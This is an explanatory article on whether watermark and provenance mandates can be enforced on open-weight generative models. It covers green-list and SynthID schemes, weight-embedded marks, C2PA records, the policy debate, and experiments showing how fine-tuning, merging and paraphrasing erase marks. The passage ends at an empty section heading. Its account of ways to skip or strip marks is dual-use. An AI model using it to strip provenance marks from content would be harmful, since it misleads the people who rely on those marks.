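# The objection that watermark mandates cannot be enforced on open-weight generative models

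## How AI output is marked, and what open weights change

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Marking adds a signal to that output that software can read later, so that a newsroom or an online platform can check whether a model made it. The European Union and some other jurisdictions now have marking mandates, which are laws that require this. Engineers designed most marking techniques for services such as Gemini or Claude, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users receive only its output. By contrast, an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are a file that anyone can download and run, regardless of the licence terms.

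A developer can put a mark in three places:

- **The sampling software.** A language model only computes probabilities, and a separate program turns them into output. A sampling-time watermark comes from that program.
- **The weights.** A weights-embedded watermark comes from the trained parameters themselves, whatever software runs them.
- **The finished file.** Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin that travels attached to the file.

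Watermarks are hidden patterns in the content. Signed metadata leaves the content alone and sits beside it.

### Marks added during sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more. Software called a sampler converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Several words would often do equally well, so the choice among them can carry a watermark.

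The best-known method is the "green list" scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. With a secret key, it works like this for every token:

1. The sampler combines the key with the preceding token and computes a hash, a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same inputs.
2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
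3. The sampler adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The split changes with the preceding token, so no token is always green. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the sampler picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model gives a red token a 99.9% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", a green alternative at 0.1% rises only to 0.7%, and the sentence almost always comes out unchanged. The watermark is therefore stronger where the wording can vary and weaker in code, set phrases and quotations.

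The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A writer who knows nothing of the key will hit green about a share γ of the time, by luck. The test measures how far the count exceeds luck:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens and γ the green share. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 should contain 100 green tokens, give or take about 7. A count of 130 gives a z of 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.2, which is a clear detection. A count of 108 gives a z of 1.1, which unmarked text reaches about one time in eight, so it is no evidence of a mark.

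Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Marked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating memorised text. Shorter texts are also harder to detect, since a text that is 65% green scores 4.2 at 200 tokens but only 2.1 at 50.

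SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind uses on its Gemini chatbot, replaces the green list with a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). The sampler first draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, eight for a three-round tournament. It uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score advances, ties are broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high.

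The tournament preserves text quality better than the green list. With two candidates per match, it leaves the model's probabilities for each token unchanged when averaged over the random seeds, whereas the green list always shifts them. Dathathri and colleagues compared marked and unmarked answers across roughly 20 million Gemini responses and found that the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, well within noise.

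Like the green list, SynthID-Text changes only the sampling step. So does the mark on Claude's text, which is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Even on a hosted service, changes to sampling can affect the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry it if a customer changes the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, or two related settings.

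Google also uses the SynthID name for an image tool that works differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate encoder that adds an invisible pattern to the pixels after the generator has finished, so Google can use it with any image model. This is not strictly sampling, but the difference hardly matters for open weights, because the encoder is also an extra program that somebody has to run. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tool has marked over 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI now adds SynthID to its images alongside signed metadata.

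### Marks built into the weights

If the sampler is the weak point, a developer can try to train the model to produce the pattern without it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", an ordinary model running with a watermarking sampler. In one version, the student learned to match the teacher's adjusted probabilities token by token. In the other, it trained on 640,000 watermarked passages that the teacher had generated. Afterwards, the student favoured green tokens even with a plain sampler, and the original detector could find the watermark.

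Other methods skip the training and edit the weights directly. GaussMark, which *MarkTune* (2025) builds on, adds a small amount of random noise, generated from a secret key, to some of the model's weights. This shifts the output slightly in a way that only someone with the key can test for. *OpenStamp* (2026) writes the watermark into the model's last layer, which produces the token scores. In each case the developer releases weights that already carry the mark and keeps the key or detector private.

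### Signed records of a file's history

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its records are called Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) divides each record into three components. Assertions are statements about the file, for instance that a generative model created it or that someone edited it. A claim ties the assertions together and links them to the signer. A digital signature then seals the record.

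Every record must contain at least two assertions. One lists what the signer says was done to the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it. The other ties the record to the file with a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Software that opens the file recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers. When somebody edits the file with a compatible program, the program writes a new record that refers to the old one, so a picture's history can be traced back to the camera or model it came from.

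A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not that the picture is true. A missing record shows nothing, because the standard is opt-in and, as C2PA confirms, people can remove the metadata. They often do so by accident, since taking a screenshot or saving in another format can be enough. Text loses its metadata even more easily. Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that copying text into an email leaves all file-level metadata behind. Gleichauf and Geer (2024) note in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* that a document whose signature is lost looks exactly like one that never had one. C2PA's partial remedy is to pair the record with a watermark or a stored fingerprint, so that software can look up a lost record online.

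A developer can use the same standard to sign synthetic content as made by a model, and a camera maker can use it to sign authentic content as captured by a lens, as Google does with photos from recent Pixel phones. Marking synthetic content works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. Signing authentic content doesn't require their cooperation, because the camera or the news agency does the signing. But it helps only with signed material, and an unsigned photograph may still be genuine.

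### What changes when the weights are public

A user of a hosted service sends a prompt and gets text back, but cannot reach the model, the sampler or the watermark key, which are all on the provider's machines. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao et al., 2025) contrasts this with a downloaded model, where the user holds the weights and picks the sampler.

Users who choose their own sampling software can avoid sampling-time watermarks. The weights compute the same probabilities as before, and any standard program can draw tokens from them without using a watermark key. Gu and colleagues note that a user may produce unmarked text unintentionally, simply by running the model with ordinary software.

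Users can also change the weights, and many do. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) lists the common modifications: storing the weights at lower precision so that they fit on a cheaper machine, deleting some of them, merging two models, and fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. People do these things for everyday reasons, such as cost or a specialised task, and then share the results. The paper cites almost 200,000 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as a sign of how normal this is.

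Finally, the model runs on the user's own hardware. The developer has no log of its output, cannot check whether that output was watermarked, and cannot recall copies of the model already distributed if the watermark turns out to be faulty. Dathathri and colleagues, who favour watermarking and built the leading system for text, concede that this makes enforcement difficult on open models.

A mark can go missing in three quite different ways, and arguments about mandates often run them together.

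*Skipping* the mark means never adding it, by running the weights without the watermarking sampler, the image encoder or the signing tool. This is possible because these are separate programs. A watermark embedded in the weights is meant to prevent this by leaving no separate step to omit.

*Training out* the mark means changing the weights until the pattern fades. A user may do this on purpose, or by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text could remove the watermark their student model had learned. A mark's *durability* is how well it survives changes to the model. Durability hardly matters on a hosted service, where outsiders cannot change the weights.

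*Damaging* the mark happens later, when somebody alters the content by paraphrasing the text, cropping the image or stripping the metadata. Resistance to this is called robustness, and it varies a good deal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that in a 1,000-token text from a stricter version of their scheme, which bans red tokens outright, 200 changes chosen to do the most harm would still leave z at about 6.3. Full rewriting is much harder to survive. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a small test of SynthID-Text in which another model paraphrased and summarised each of five passages. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. The sample was tiny and the four originals had cleared the threshold only narrowly, so the test is weak evidence of how often rewriting succeeds in general.

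Users can skip a watermark or train it out only with open weights, because they need control of the sampler or the parameters. Anyone with a copy of the output can damage a watermark, for example by paraphrasing the text, whether it came from Gemini, Claude or a downloaded model. The ease of paraphrasing is therefore a weakness of all text watermarks and gives no special reason to exempt open-weight models from a mandate.

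## The argument that mandates cannot be enforced, and the replies

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) sets out the objection in a single paragraph. Ten researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities published the policy brief in December 2023. Interest in watermarks was high at the time, and the paragraph lists a US executive order, commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, codes of conduct from Canada and the G7, and China's rules on generative AI.

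Bommasani and colleagues worry about rules that make a developer ensure the provenance of content that others generate with its model. They write that such requirements "may be technically infeasible for open foundation models" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on). They argue that watermarks for language models did not persist once somebody modified the model, for example by fine-tuning it, and worked only if users followed certain protocols, such as running the model with the right sampler. An open-weight developer can't control whether users modify the model or how they run it. Bommasani and colleagues thought it might be more fruitful to track trustworthy content, as a camera maker does by signing photographs, because that needs only good-faith actors to take part.

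This is narrower than the claim that nobody can watermark an open model. It concerns a duty to *ensure* provenance downstream, it is hedged with "may", and its technical evidence covers text watermarks as of late 2023.

The same ten authors published a three-page version in *Science* on 11 October 2024, also titled *Considerations for governing open foundation models*. In the abstract they repeat that rules which never mention open models can still affect them unevenly, and that some proposals may disproportionately harm the people building on them. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, the shorter version keeps the watermarking point. The summary lists mandatory provenance guarantees alongside liability for downstream content, and describes such mandates as flawed because they assume somebody at the centre is in control.

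Members of the team made a much stronger claim in a blog post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* (2023), published the same week as the original brief. They wrote that requiring content provenance and making open developers liable for downstream harms "would lead to a de facto ban on open FMs" (foundation models). They present this as one of the brief's points, but the brief's discussion of provenance does not use the word "ban". The closest statement is a warning in its conclusion that liability and strict provenance requirements "may suppress" the open ecosystem.

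People also cite the US government in support of the objection, though this needs some care. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecoms and internet policy, explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that developers who release weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could be asked to remove it. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise list weaker monitoring and the inability to withdraw access among the distinctive properties of open models.

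These are the premises of the objection, but NTIA does not apply them to watermarks. The main text of its report mentions watermarking once, in a list of research topics that open weights help people to study. An endnote quotes a comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which similarly said that open models allow researchers to develop robust watermarks in public.

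NTIA recommends considering, for each risk, whether to intervene downstream instead of restricting weights, and expects that in many cases this will reduce risk the most. One of its examples is better content moderation on online platforms. This is compatible with marking, since a platform can moderate synthetic images more easily if they carry a mark its software can read.

The NTIA report formally covers only models with at least 10 billion parameters, which excludes the open models people were using to make deepfakes. In July 2024, no open text-to-image model was that large. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, has 860 million parameters. NTIA acknowledges the gap and draws on smaller models when it discusses deepfakes.

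The objection includes three separate claims: that developers cannot guarantee the watermark, that a mandate would not stop people who want to deceive, and that a mandate would amount to a ban. A reader can accept one and reject the others.

### "Developers cannot guarantee the mark"

Hardly anyone disputes this point, and even the developers of SynthID-Text concede the difficulty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the Stanford brief, and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory found no technique that is guaranteed to persist after other developers adapt a model. They note that a trivial change to the code around Stable Diffusion was enough to remove its watermark. They also mention early research on embedding text watermarks in a model's weights, and other researchers have since tried to make such watermarks more durable.

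One reply to the objection is to impose the duty at release, when the developer still has full control of the model. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, propose that any organisation developing a foundation model for public use must first demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output. It must also give the public access to the detector, so that anyone can check whether the model produced a piece of content. The paper's twelve authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An earlier version, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023), was a report for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, though it gives the experts' personal opinions and not the organisation's.

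As worded, the principle makes no exception for open weights. It calls for a detection mechanism, which need not be a watermark. A hosted provider could keep a searchable record of everything its model has produced. An open-weight developer never sees the output, so it would need either a watermark built into the weights or a classifier, which is software trained to recognise the model's typical output. Klyman and DiResta describe a promising classifier approach for images. Synthetic pictures have consistent characteristics that real photographs lack, so another image model can often regenerate them closely. This approach needs no cooperation from whoever ran the generator.

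A test before release covers only the model as released. A developer can meet the condition with a detector that works on the original model, but the detector may fail if someone else fine-tunes the model a week later. When Knott and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, after the EU had finalised its AI Act, they argued for a range of further duties, some specific to open-source generators. This suggests that they did not think the release condition was enough for those models. They also called the new detection rules no panacea and expected a continuing contest between detectors and people trying to evade them.

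Another reply is that closed developers cannot guarantee their marks either. Anyone can paraphrase watermarked text from a hosted chatbot, which can remove the mark. Klyman and DiResta add that a closed developer's mark is vulnerable if customers can fine-tune the model through its programming interface. No developer, open or closed, could therefore comply with a law that demanded a guarantee.

This is correct, but the two cases still differ. Bommasani and colleagues agree that closed models' safeguards can fail, but point out that a closed developer can restrict access when it discovers misuse. NTIA makes a similar comparison for safety features in general, noting that a hosted provider can moderate what customers send to the model and add safety-promoting data when they fine-tune it, and that neither measure works reliably once the weights are public. A company can also patch a faulty watermark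 on its own service, while an open-weight developer cannot recall the old copies.

The strongest reply to the first claim is that the law can require effort rather than a guaranteed result. A law could require developers to release their models with a working watermark switched on by default, test how well it survives common changes such as fine-tuning, and make a detector available. It could also hold anyone who removes the watermark responsible. The infeasibility argument in the Stanford brief does not apply to such a duty, because the developer would not have to ensure anything about other people's copies.

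A "reasonable effort" standard is hard to define when the best available mark may be fragile. The practical burden is also heavier for open developers, who according to Bommasani and colleagues are more likely to be short of resources than the largest AI companies. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* points out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so somebody has to coordinate the detectors if a newsroom is to check an image of unknown origin. That would be manageable with five large companies but much harder with thousands of modified models, whose makers may have no budget or lawyer.

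### "A mandate would not stop deceivers"

A duty of effort gives developers something they can comply with. Whether their compliance would do much good is a separate matter.

Klyman and DiResta argue that marking is a poor defence against people who set out to manipulate others. Someone running a disinformation campaign can strip the mark or choose a model that never had one. A national law doesn't change this much, since people can download unmarked models from anywhere. They also worry about side effects. If the public learns that AI images carry a mark, an unmarked fake will look more genuine than before. A propagandist could also add a fake mark to a real photograph, so that detectors report an embarrassing event as synthetic. (That second trick works against closed models' marks too, so it tells against watermarks in general.)

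The usual reply is that determined deceivers produce only some of the synthetic content in circulation, and the rest is worth identifying too. Brookings describes the realistic objective as making evasion harder, so that tools can identify most AI-generated content. In practice, this means content from popular models. Klyman and DiResta also consider watermarking worth pursuing because it "injects frictions for the average user" and will probably reduce the volume of manipulative content, though they see it as "only a minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries".

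Defaults may matter for open models as well. In its comment to NTIA, the software platform GitHub argued that even content posted publicly online is obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. If most users get their models from a few well-known pages, a watermark that comes with those versions will reach most users. But Hugging Face pointed out in its own comment that people can also pass weights to one another directly or by file sharing.

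Many people who make synthetic media have no reason to remove a mark. NTIA reports that campaigners in India's 2024 election used open models to make videos in which politicians addressed voters by name. Observers worried that voters would mistake the videos for real recordings. At least some accounts after the election found that this had not happened, and that the tools had mainly helped politicians speak to people in more of the country's 22 official languages. A campaign that works openly and has a reputation to lose might well leave a default mark in place, but someone forging an opponent's confession would remove it.

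The share of synthetic images that a detector catches depends heavily on whose images are counted. As an invented example, suppose people generate 1,000 synthetic images, 900 by ordinary users and 100 by deceivers. The mark survives on 80% of the ordinary images and 10% of the deceptive ones, and the detector never makes a mistake.

| | Images | Still marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 900 | 720 | 180 |
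| Deceivers | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 730 | 270 |

The mark identifies 73% of all the synthetic images but only 10% of the deceptive ones. A regulator who called this a success and a critic who called it a failure could therefore both cite accurate figures. If better defaults led ordinary users to keep the mark on 95% of their images, the overall rate would rise to 86.5%, but the rate for deceptive images would stay at 10%.

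If 9,000 genuine photographs, none of them marked, are added to the set, 1% of the 10,000 images are deceptive. After the detector removes the 730 marked images, 90 of the remaining 9,270 are deceptive, which is still about 1%. The share of synthetic images has fallen from 10% to 2.9%. The mark therefore helps someone who wants to keep AI images out of an archive or a training set, but it barely helps a journalist judge whether an unmarked picture is deceptive.

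The 10% figure is an assumption, and not all real deceivers are sophisticated. Two of the best-known cases in NTIA's report involved closed tools. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with a proprietary model, discouraged them from voting in the primary. The fake intimate images of Taylor Swift that spread in the same period also came from a closed model. So suppose that 40 of the 100 deceivers use a hosted service that marks everything, and that half of their marks survive. If the other 60 use open models and 10% of them leave the mark in, the detector catches 26 deceptive images instead of 10. Marking the hosted service accounts for 20 of those, and the open-weight part of the mandate accounts for six.

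Some harms occur even when the watermark survives. A person who receives a robocall has no detector to hand. Sexual images of real people do harm whether or not viewers believe them, and NTIA notes that such material can injure its targets even when it is entirely synthetic. A marking rule is not designed to prevent people from making these images, yet they are the harm for which the evidence against open models is strongest. Bommasani and colleagues found little proof that open weights add to most other risks, but accepted that people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

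Objectors think governments should focus on the distribution of disinformation. Bommasani and colleagues argue that influence campaigns have more trouble spreading their material than producing it, so the platforms that control its reach are the better target. NTIA found opinion divided on this, since a large enough volume of cheap fakes could overwhelm the platforms' moderators. It also wrote that malicious actors can exploit the absence of "detection, disclosure, or labeling" to influence elections with synthetic media. The two positions can be combined, because a platform that finds a mark can label the image automatically, which leaves its moderators more time for unmarked images. Brookings, however, expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings, the ones politicians tend to mention when they propose a mandate.

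### "A mandate would amount to a ban"

The blog post joins two policies, provenance requirements and liability for downstream harms, and predicts a ban from the pair. It doesn't make clear whether either would be enough alone. Liability could plausibly deter releases without any help, because a small developer cannot insure itself against everything that strangers might do with its model. Marking needs a longer argument:

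1. The law makes the developer responsible for ensuring that all output from its model carries a mark, including output from copies that other people have modified.
2. No known technique can ensure this once the weights are public.
3. A developer who releases weights will therefore break the law sooner or later.
4. The only safe course is to keep the weights private.

The steps follow from one another, and the second still had wide support when Klyman and DiResta wrote in 2024. The first step is the weak one because it describes only one possible mandate, and not a particularly likely one. If the law requires only a working watermark in the version the developer publishes, the developer can comply and still release the model. The same is true if the duty falls on whoever offers the model to the public as a service.

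Knott and colleagues' proposal comes closer to a ban than most, because it makes release conditional on a reliable detector. Its effect depends on how a regulator interprets "reliable". If the detector only has to work on ordinary output from the published model, many open developers could probably pass. If detection must also survive fine-tuning by a hostile user, the regulator would have to refuse any model whose developer could not show this, and the blog post's prediction would be about right.

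A real ban would also need much more justification than a labelling rule. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence at the time did not support restricting open weights, but it did not rule out doing so later. It warned that restrictions could hamper safety research and push investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not follow. Several commenters told the agency that publishing weights is speech under the First Amendment, as some US courts have held for source code. Legal scholars disagree, but an American marking law that effectively banned open weights would probably face the same challenge.

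Klyman and DiResta warn that a mandate for all generative models could restrict how other developers adapt them, a harm that is less dramatic but seems more likely. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, or a hobbyist who compresses one to fit on a laptop, may damage a watermark embedded in its weights without knowing it is there. If the law held them responsible, they would have to test for a watermark somebody else designed, perhaps without access to the detector. Exempting them would protect this work, but it would also give anyone who wanted an unmarked model an easy explanation for having one.

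## Experiments on watermarks built into released weights

Building a watermark into a model's weights blocks the easiest way to evade a mandate, which is to skip a separate watermarking step. Users can still remove the watermark by training the model further, so most experiments test its durability by modifying a watermarked model in some common way and checking whether a detector still recognises its text.

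Papers usually report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of marked texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. Some allow 5% false alarms, which makes the same watermark look stronger. Random guessing would catch 1% of marked texts at the first setting and 5% at the second.

### How developers put a mark in the weights

Gu and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, to build watermarks into a model's weights. They used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, as both teacher and student, and trained the student for 5,000 steps. With the green-list watermark, half of the student's 200-token passages had watermark scores that unmarked text would reach less than once in 100 million tries. The student's text lost about as much quality as text from the watermarking sampler. Perplexity, which measures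 how surprising a text looks to another model (lower is usually better), was 11.8 for the unmarked model, 16.5 with the watermarking sampler and 17.6 for the student.

Subtler watermark patterns were harder for the student model to learn. When the green list depended on the last two tokens instead of only the last one, 10% of unmarked texts scored at least as high as the student's median passage.

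GaussMark, which edits the weights by adding secret noise to some of them, needs a different kind of detector. To test a text, the detector works out the gradient g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely, and measures how well g lines up with the noise, ξ:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here σ is the size of the noise. Text from the marked model tends to give a high ψ. For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

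Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler edit called Unremovable. An extra layer at the end of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty. The detector adds up the bonuses of the tokens in a text.

*OpenStamp* makes the bonuses depend on the context. The developer prepares 254 green lists and changes the weights of the model's last layer by a matrix ΔW = GSP, which has three parts:

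1. P converts the model's internal state into a form in which passages with similar meanings look alike.
2. S uses the result to choose among the green lists, often blending several.
3. G raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists.

A paraphrase therefore tends to select the same lists as the original. When another model paraphrased text from a marked Llama 2 7B, the detector still detected 91% of it with a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector compares the probability of each token under the marked model and under the unmarked original, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The developer must keep the original last layer private, because anyone with both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other. *OpenStamp* therefore cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

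### Why further training erases the pattern

The further training that removed Gu and colleagues' watermark used OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Xue and colleagues later investigated the cause in Llama 3 8B and found that further training on ordinary text destroyed the watermark, while training on watermarked text preserved it. Ordinary text contains many red tokens, and learning to predict them undoes the model's preference for green ones. People who fine-tune a model nearly always use unmarked text, so they weaken the watermark without intending to.

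Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, tried to make removal costly. They first found that distillation works badly with specialised models. They combined it with maths training in three different ways, and each time Llama 2 7B's score on a set of school maths problems fell to nearly zero. So they distilled the watermark into the general model once and transferred the resulting change to specialised versions:

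marked specialised weights = specialised weights + λ × (marked general weights − general weights)

The factor λ sets the strength of the watermark. Watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B for maths, chat and question answering kept their abilities, and a watermarked passage scored higher than a human-written one on the detection test 90–92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a chat version of Pythia, a smaller model, the figure was only 61%.

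Chen and colleagues then trained the watermarked maths and question-answering models on web text. After 400 steps, both the watermark and the specialised ability had declined sharply. They regard this as a defence, because a user who removes the watermark also loses the ability.

The loss of maths ability would matter to someone who wants an unmarked maths tutor, but not to a propagandist who wants fluent news articles. Retraining the model for another task also removes the mark, even if the person doing it doesn't intend to.

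The link between the watermark and the skill is also open to doubt. A maths model retrained on general web text may well forget maths whether or not it carries a watermark. Chen and colleagues also explain their method's success by showing that the watermark's changes to the weights are almost at right angles to the changes from fine-tuning. If the changes are that independent, a user could probably remove the watermark and keep the skill.

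### Which everyday modifications a mark survives

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison. They put four existing watermarks and a variant of their own into Llama 2 7B. They then modified each marked model in the usual ways: quantization (lower precision), pruning (deleting some weights), merging with the unmarked original, and fine-tuning on web text or maths problems.

For each combination, they generated 100 news-style passages of 200 tokens. The table gives some of the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. "KTH" is a sampling-time scheme based on a long secret sequence of numbers. The fine-tuning rows are for training that updates all the weights.

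| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Distilled KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 98% | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned (WANDA) | 100% | 79% | not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
| Web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
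| Web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |

Each rate comes from only 100 passages, so one near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way, and small differences between schemes mean little. The differences between modifications are much larger. Quantization and pruning barely weakened the watermarks, probably because both try to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. Fine-tuning on web text left every watermark close to useless without making the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity.

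Lighter fine-tuning did less damage. LoRA, a popular method that takes less compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. After 2,500 steps of LoRA training on maths, the detector still caught 99% of news passages with the distilled green list and 96% with GaussMark. But the watermark was noticeably weaker on maths text, so a general test can miss a watermark's failure on the kind of text the modified model was made to write.

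The team's own variant kept the green-list watermark out of the weights that fine-tuning had changed to erase it. This may have helped a little with merging (59% against 50% at equal shares), but after 2,500 training steps on web text the rate was 22% with or without the change. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing scheme was durable enough.

### Attempts to make marks last

Training on more watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a separate test on a small GPT-2-type model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the green-list watermark with about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 47% for the standard version. After maths training, it caught 81%, compared with 48%. However, the watermark still faded, and the method took over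 200 times as much data, which would be expensive with a large model.

Xue and colleagues instead trained the detector and the model together, so that the detector detects the pattern the model has actually learned. They also trained the model so that the mark would survive the weight changes most likely to erase it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their detector caught 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods caught 48% and 23%.

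*MarkTune* starts from GaussMark and uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for text that scores high on the detector and penalising poor writing. On news passages from Llama 2 7B, this raised detection from 71% to 98% at a 1% false-alarm rate, close to the best sampling-time watermarks. The mark remained useful after 1,500 steps of LoRA training, mainly because it started stronger. The test did not include fine-tuning all the weights, which was much more destructive in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments.

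Researchers have made the clearest progress in helping watermarks survive merging, which is popular because it combines the skills of several models with little computation. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its watermark when merged. At every training step, they blended the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and adjusted the weights so that the blend would also produce the watermark. With one common merging method, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was on average 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation. Even a small developer could afford the training, which took six hours on eight graphics processors instead of four hours on four.

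The same experiments also show that ordinary fine-tuning can make a watermark much harder to detect. Before merging, the team fine-tuned the marked model on German or maths, as a normal user might. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the training and to 28–40% on other text. Merging two of these specialised models recovered some of the loss. The fine-tuning was not intended to remove the mark, so the result bears directly on the worry that a mandate would catch out people who adapt models in good faith. Even if a developer released a model with an excellent watermark, most text from these adapted versions could go undetected.

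*OpenStamp* (August 2026) reports the best results so far under several of these changes. Its comparison on Llama 2 7B, at 1% false alarms, included instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests:

| Scheme | As released | 4-bit quantization | Instruction-tuned, news text | Instruction-tuned, answers to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
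| Distilled green list | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

OpenStamp is level with Unremovable in the last column, which is the most relevant to a chatbot. On Mistral 7B, OpenStamp was behind, at 45% to Unremovable's 59%. The instruction tuning used LoRA only on the model's inner layers. Both leading schemes keep their watermark in the final layer, which this training did not change, so their high scores on news text are partly a result of the set-up.

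In a harsher test that included the final layer, *OpenStamp* used LoRA to train the marked models on web text and measured detection every 500 steps up to 2,500, or about 60 million tokens. Detection of all four watermarks declined on both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. OpenStamp's watermark remained the most detectable, but the paper plots the detection rates without listing them, so the size of its lead is less clear than the ranking.

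### What the proofs cover

*Provably robust watermarks for open-source language models*, by Christ and colleagues, answers the objection less directly than its title suggests, because its guarantee depends on who is trying to remove the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the adversary in that work as random and the scenario as unrealistic. A guarantee against random changes gives little assurance against fine-tuning, which changes weights in a consistent direction.

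The scheme's extra final layer is easy to find and disable because prominent open models don't have one. It also favours the same tokens in every context, and *OpenStamp* points out that outsiders can work out such a fixed preference from the model's text.

*MarkTune* proves that its detector keeps to its stated false-alarm rate on any text unrelated to the key. This matters to a newsroom or a university, where a false alarm may lead to an accusation. The paper also gives a lower limit on how often the detector succeeds, but only for a simplified model in which, roughly, everything except the last layer is frozen and training is perfect. Neither result covers fine-tuning by someone else.

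OpenStamp has no equivalent guarantee about false alarms. Its typical score on unmarked text varies by source, so a threshold set on human news articles may not give the same false alarm rate on essays or on another model's output.

### Determined users and larger models

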